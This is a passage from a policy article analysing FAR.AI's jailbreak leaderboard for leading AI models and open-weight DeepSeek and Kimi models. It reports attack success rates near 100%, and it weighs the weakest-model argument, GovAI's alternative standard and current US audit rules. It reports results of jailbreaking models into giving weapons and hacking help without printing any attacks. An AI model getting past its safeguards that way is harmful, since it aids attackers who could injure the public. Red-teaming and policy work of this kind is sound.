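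Such a centre would make well-protected models more valuable. A person who tried to get weapons advice from Claude and then turned to Grok could come to officials' attention between the two attempts. Without it, an attacker can start over with each new provider. Someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware leaves no record with any provider.

### Open-weight models

FAR.AI's July ranking leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's filters. Timm and colleagues note that people who run a model themselves can also interfere directly with how it produces answers. Davies reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

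FAR.AI has published separate tests of two leading Chinese models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) examines Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Test published | Harmful requests answered without an attack | Attack success rate |
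|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | May 11, 2026 | 0% | 98–100% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 9, 2026 | 0.3% | Up to 99.4% |

These rates measure how often a few chosen attacks worked on individual requests, so they aren't directly comparable with the July counts of universal jailbreaks. But an attack that succeeded as often on the July requests would easily have passed the 75% threshold.

Like Grok and Gemini, both models refused nearly every harmful request when FAR.AI used no attack. A company that tested only plain requests would have thought its model was safe.

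DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can repair an open-weight model after its release. The developer can improve the next version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it.

### What fixing Grok and Gemini would gain

Taken literally, the weakest-model argument implies that fixing Grok and Gemini would achieve nothing while DeepSeek and Kimi remain available and at least as easy to break. This is close to true for biological threats. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four headline models, but its attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked at least 98% of the time in every domain, including this one.

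In the other domains too, a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model FAR.AI used to prepare its grading, could have given an attacker some kind of answer to most of the July requests.

The best reply is that the open-weight models were less capable, so their answers were less dangerous. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models.

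The gap was also large in hacking. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. An attacker who wanted to take over the whole network would have had good reason to prefer one of the American models, if it could be jailbroken.

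On this view, the weakest-model argument applies separately at each level of difficulty. For tasks that open-weight models can do, better safeguards on Grok and Gemini add little protection. Harder tasks require models that run only on a company's servers, so protection depends on whichever of those capable models has the weakest safeguards. Strengthening that model's safeguards helps until an open-weight model catches up, which could take about eight months by CAISI's estimate.

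It is unclear how much longer the July models will stay ahead of open-weight models. CAISI compared the Chinese models with the best American ones, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had a smaller lead. Open-weight models have also improved since the test. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported in October that the new Kimi had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model FAR.AI tested in July, on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on November 4.

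Hacking may be an exception. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities. This is sensible for an open-weight model, because a jailbreak that gets past refusals still can't supply a skill the model lacks. It was also a change from Kimi K3, whose safeguards had allowed it to help develop exploits. Someone with the weights might restore some of the lost ability through further training. FAR.AI's 99.4% figure also does not show how good the new model's cyber answers are.

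Terrorists can use huge models on someone else's equipment, which weakens another possible reply, that such models are hard to run. FAR.AI carried out all its attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API. Few terrorists own the equipment to run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters would take up about 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill 19 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece.

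Convenience still affects which tools people choose. Former Boko Haram members named six tools, and five were American services, although the sixth was DeepSeek and most of this use came before the latest Chinese models were released.

By December 2026, repairing Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably do little to reduce the total risk. Safeguarding their successors would help more. If Google's and SpaceXAI's next models are ahead of the open-weight ones, their safeguards will matter most while they stay ahead. Companies can also reuse safeguards from one model to the next, as Anthropic did when it carried its chemical and biological weapons classifiers over from earlier models to Fable 5.

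### What outside experts said

When FAR.AI released its results, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard University, said that a major misuse incident in the near or medium term would "almost certainly" involve a system released without state-of-the-art safeguards. He also said AI researchers widely expect that particularly grim incidents are probably months away, not years.

His prediction is plausible, but it covers DeepSeek and Kimi as well as Grok and Gemini, so it doesn't tell us which model to worry about most. The US government's covert tests are also a reason not to treat it as a guarantee for the best-protected companies, since investigators got usable attack plans from earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT too.

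Anka Reuel, who studies AI policy at Stanford University, thinks every model should have the kind of safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI use. She said some companies clearly know how to stop at least these attacks, and asked why others don't do the same.

A lack of technical ability is probably not the main reason some safeguards are weak. In Davies's data, scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097). Davies attributed the improvement in safeguards to engineering investment, so a company can build a very good model and still protect it badly.

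Incentives are a more likely explanation. Good safeguards need staff and computing power, and they irritate customers whose harmless requests get blocked, but most of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company. If the weakest-model argument is right, the problem is worse, because a company can spend heavily on safeguards and barely reduce the overall danger while a competitor's model stays open to attack. The competitor may even attract users who dislike refusals.

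FAR.AI's Adam Gleave wants outside standards and regulation for this reason. He called it "nonsense" to rely on voluntary commitments and said that AI models are less regulated than restaurants. More optimistically, he concluded that defence is possible, since two companies withstood the attacks, and that outsiders can test for it systematically. FAR.AI could gain customers from mandatory testing, but that doesn't change the test results behind his claim that defence is possible.

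Few people seem to have criticised the leaderboard in public, apart from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who objected that jailbreaks differ in severity. Researchers who were not discussing the leaderboard raise a different challenge. Juelich argues that the usual focus on chemical and biological weapons overlooks how terrorist groups actually use AI. Hersman gives surveillance, choosing targets and basic bomb-making as examples. Former Boko Haram members also described asking AI for tactical advice and help with captured weapons.

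FAR.AI's explosives domain covers some of this, including operational planning, but much of the rest falls outside its five domains. Other testers have found weak protection there. ASIS International reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, most of them open-weight, with prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, and that they refused only 57% of the time. The testers used no jailbreaks.

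FAR.AI had good reason to choose five domains where the worst outcomes are most severe, but a model could pass its test in all five and still help someone plan an ambush.

### The Minimal Standard as a policy tool

FAR.AI wants governments to use its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under Version 1.0, a model's safeguards should stop any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help in the five domains. Developers can meet the standard with defences that competitors have already publicly described and deployed.

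In its launch post, FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public purchases, use it to direct limited testing budgets, and refer to it in international talks about what to expect from leading models.

Directing tests is the easiest of these to adopt because it needs no new law. A government tester could use the July results to focus on Grok and Gemini in the domains where they failed, including explosives and nuclear material. Those two domains get less official attention. CAISI's testing agreements with developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

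A purchasing rule would have more force, but only over developers that want government contracts. A ministry that buys an AI model for office work won't use it to build a bomb, so the rule protects the public only if the developer makes the model safer for everyone to win the contract. That could work for Google and SpaceXAI if they value government business enough, but it would do little about a Chinese open-weight model that the ministry never planned to buy.

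Any rule would also need an exact definition of failure, since "easily discovered" sets no measurable threshold. Timm and colleagues write that any universal jailbreak in such severe domains suggests a need for better safeguards. But whether a tester finds one depends on how many attacks they try, and even 1,000 random attacks can all fail when many others would work.

The standard is therefore better suited to ruling models out than to approving them. FAR.AI agrees that a pass does not certify a model as secure, while a failure shows that the model lacks protections its competitors already have. Citing "meets the Minimal Standard" on a government's list of approved models would be a poor use of the test.

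FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. It needs to, because a developer could otherwise train a model to resist the listed techniques and little else. But revisions also make the standard harder to write into law. A law that cites Version 1.0 would soon be out of date, and one that cites the latest version would let a private organisation that sells red-teaming decide what the law requires. A public body could avoid this by reviewing each version before adopting it.

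GovAI's proposed common standard for safeguards against biological misuse has a different design.

| | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber | Biological misuse |
| Level required | The same minimum for every leading model | Rises as the model becomes more useful for biological harm |
| Who reports | An outside tester | Developers, using shared benchmarks |
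| After a jailbreak | Whether the model gives specific, relevant help | How easy the bypass was, and how well the model then performs |
| Legitimate researchers | Not covered | Special access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight |
| Result | Shows whether a model falls short | Could lead to "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker |
| Stage reached | Applied to models from four companies | Seven recommendations and a preliminary framework |

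GovAI's approach fits the weakest-model argument better in one respect. A poorly protected model is a serious problem only if it is capable enough to help someone cause harm, and GovAI would demand more of a model as it becomes more capable. GovAI also proposes that developers report how well a model performs after someone bypasses its safeguards, which would help answer Shah's objection about severity.

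FAR.AI's standard is more practical for now because a tester can apply it without the developer's cooperation. It also covers the domains where FAR.AI found Grok's and Gemini's safeguards weak, whereas GovAI's standard is limited to biology, where they held. FAR.AI's attacks could serve as one of the shared benchmarks that GovAI recommends. Both standards would need a way to handle open-weight models, since no developer can add a filter to a copy on someone else's computer.

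### What current rules require

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety reports, but no rule described here requires a model to withstand a particular set of attacks. A company can accurately describe weak safeguards in such a report, although publication gives outsiders something to check.

An Illinois law goes further by requiring outside auditors to evaluate these companies' safety practices, but it had not yet taken effect when FAR.AI published its results. How much it achieves will depend on whether auditors attack the models themselves or mainly check that a company has followed its own procedures. An auditor who only checked procedures could approve a company even if its model's safeguards could be broken for $58.

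The federal government had set no specific safety requirements by the end of July. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to create a voluntary system for reviewing models before release and a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. Measuring capabilities does not show whether a model's safeguards hold.

Companies have since made further promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

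The accord therefore covers the developers of all four models in FAR.AI's headline comparison, including the two that did badly. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the six companies. Auditors could use the Minimal Standard or something like it, but hiring an auditor does not by itself commit a company to any test. The commitments are voluntary, the arrangement Gleave rejected.
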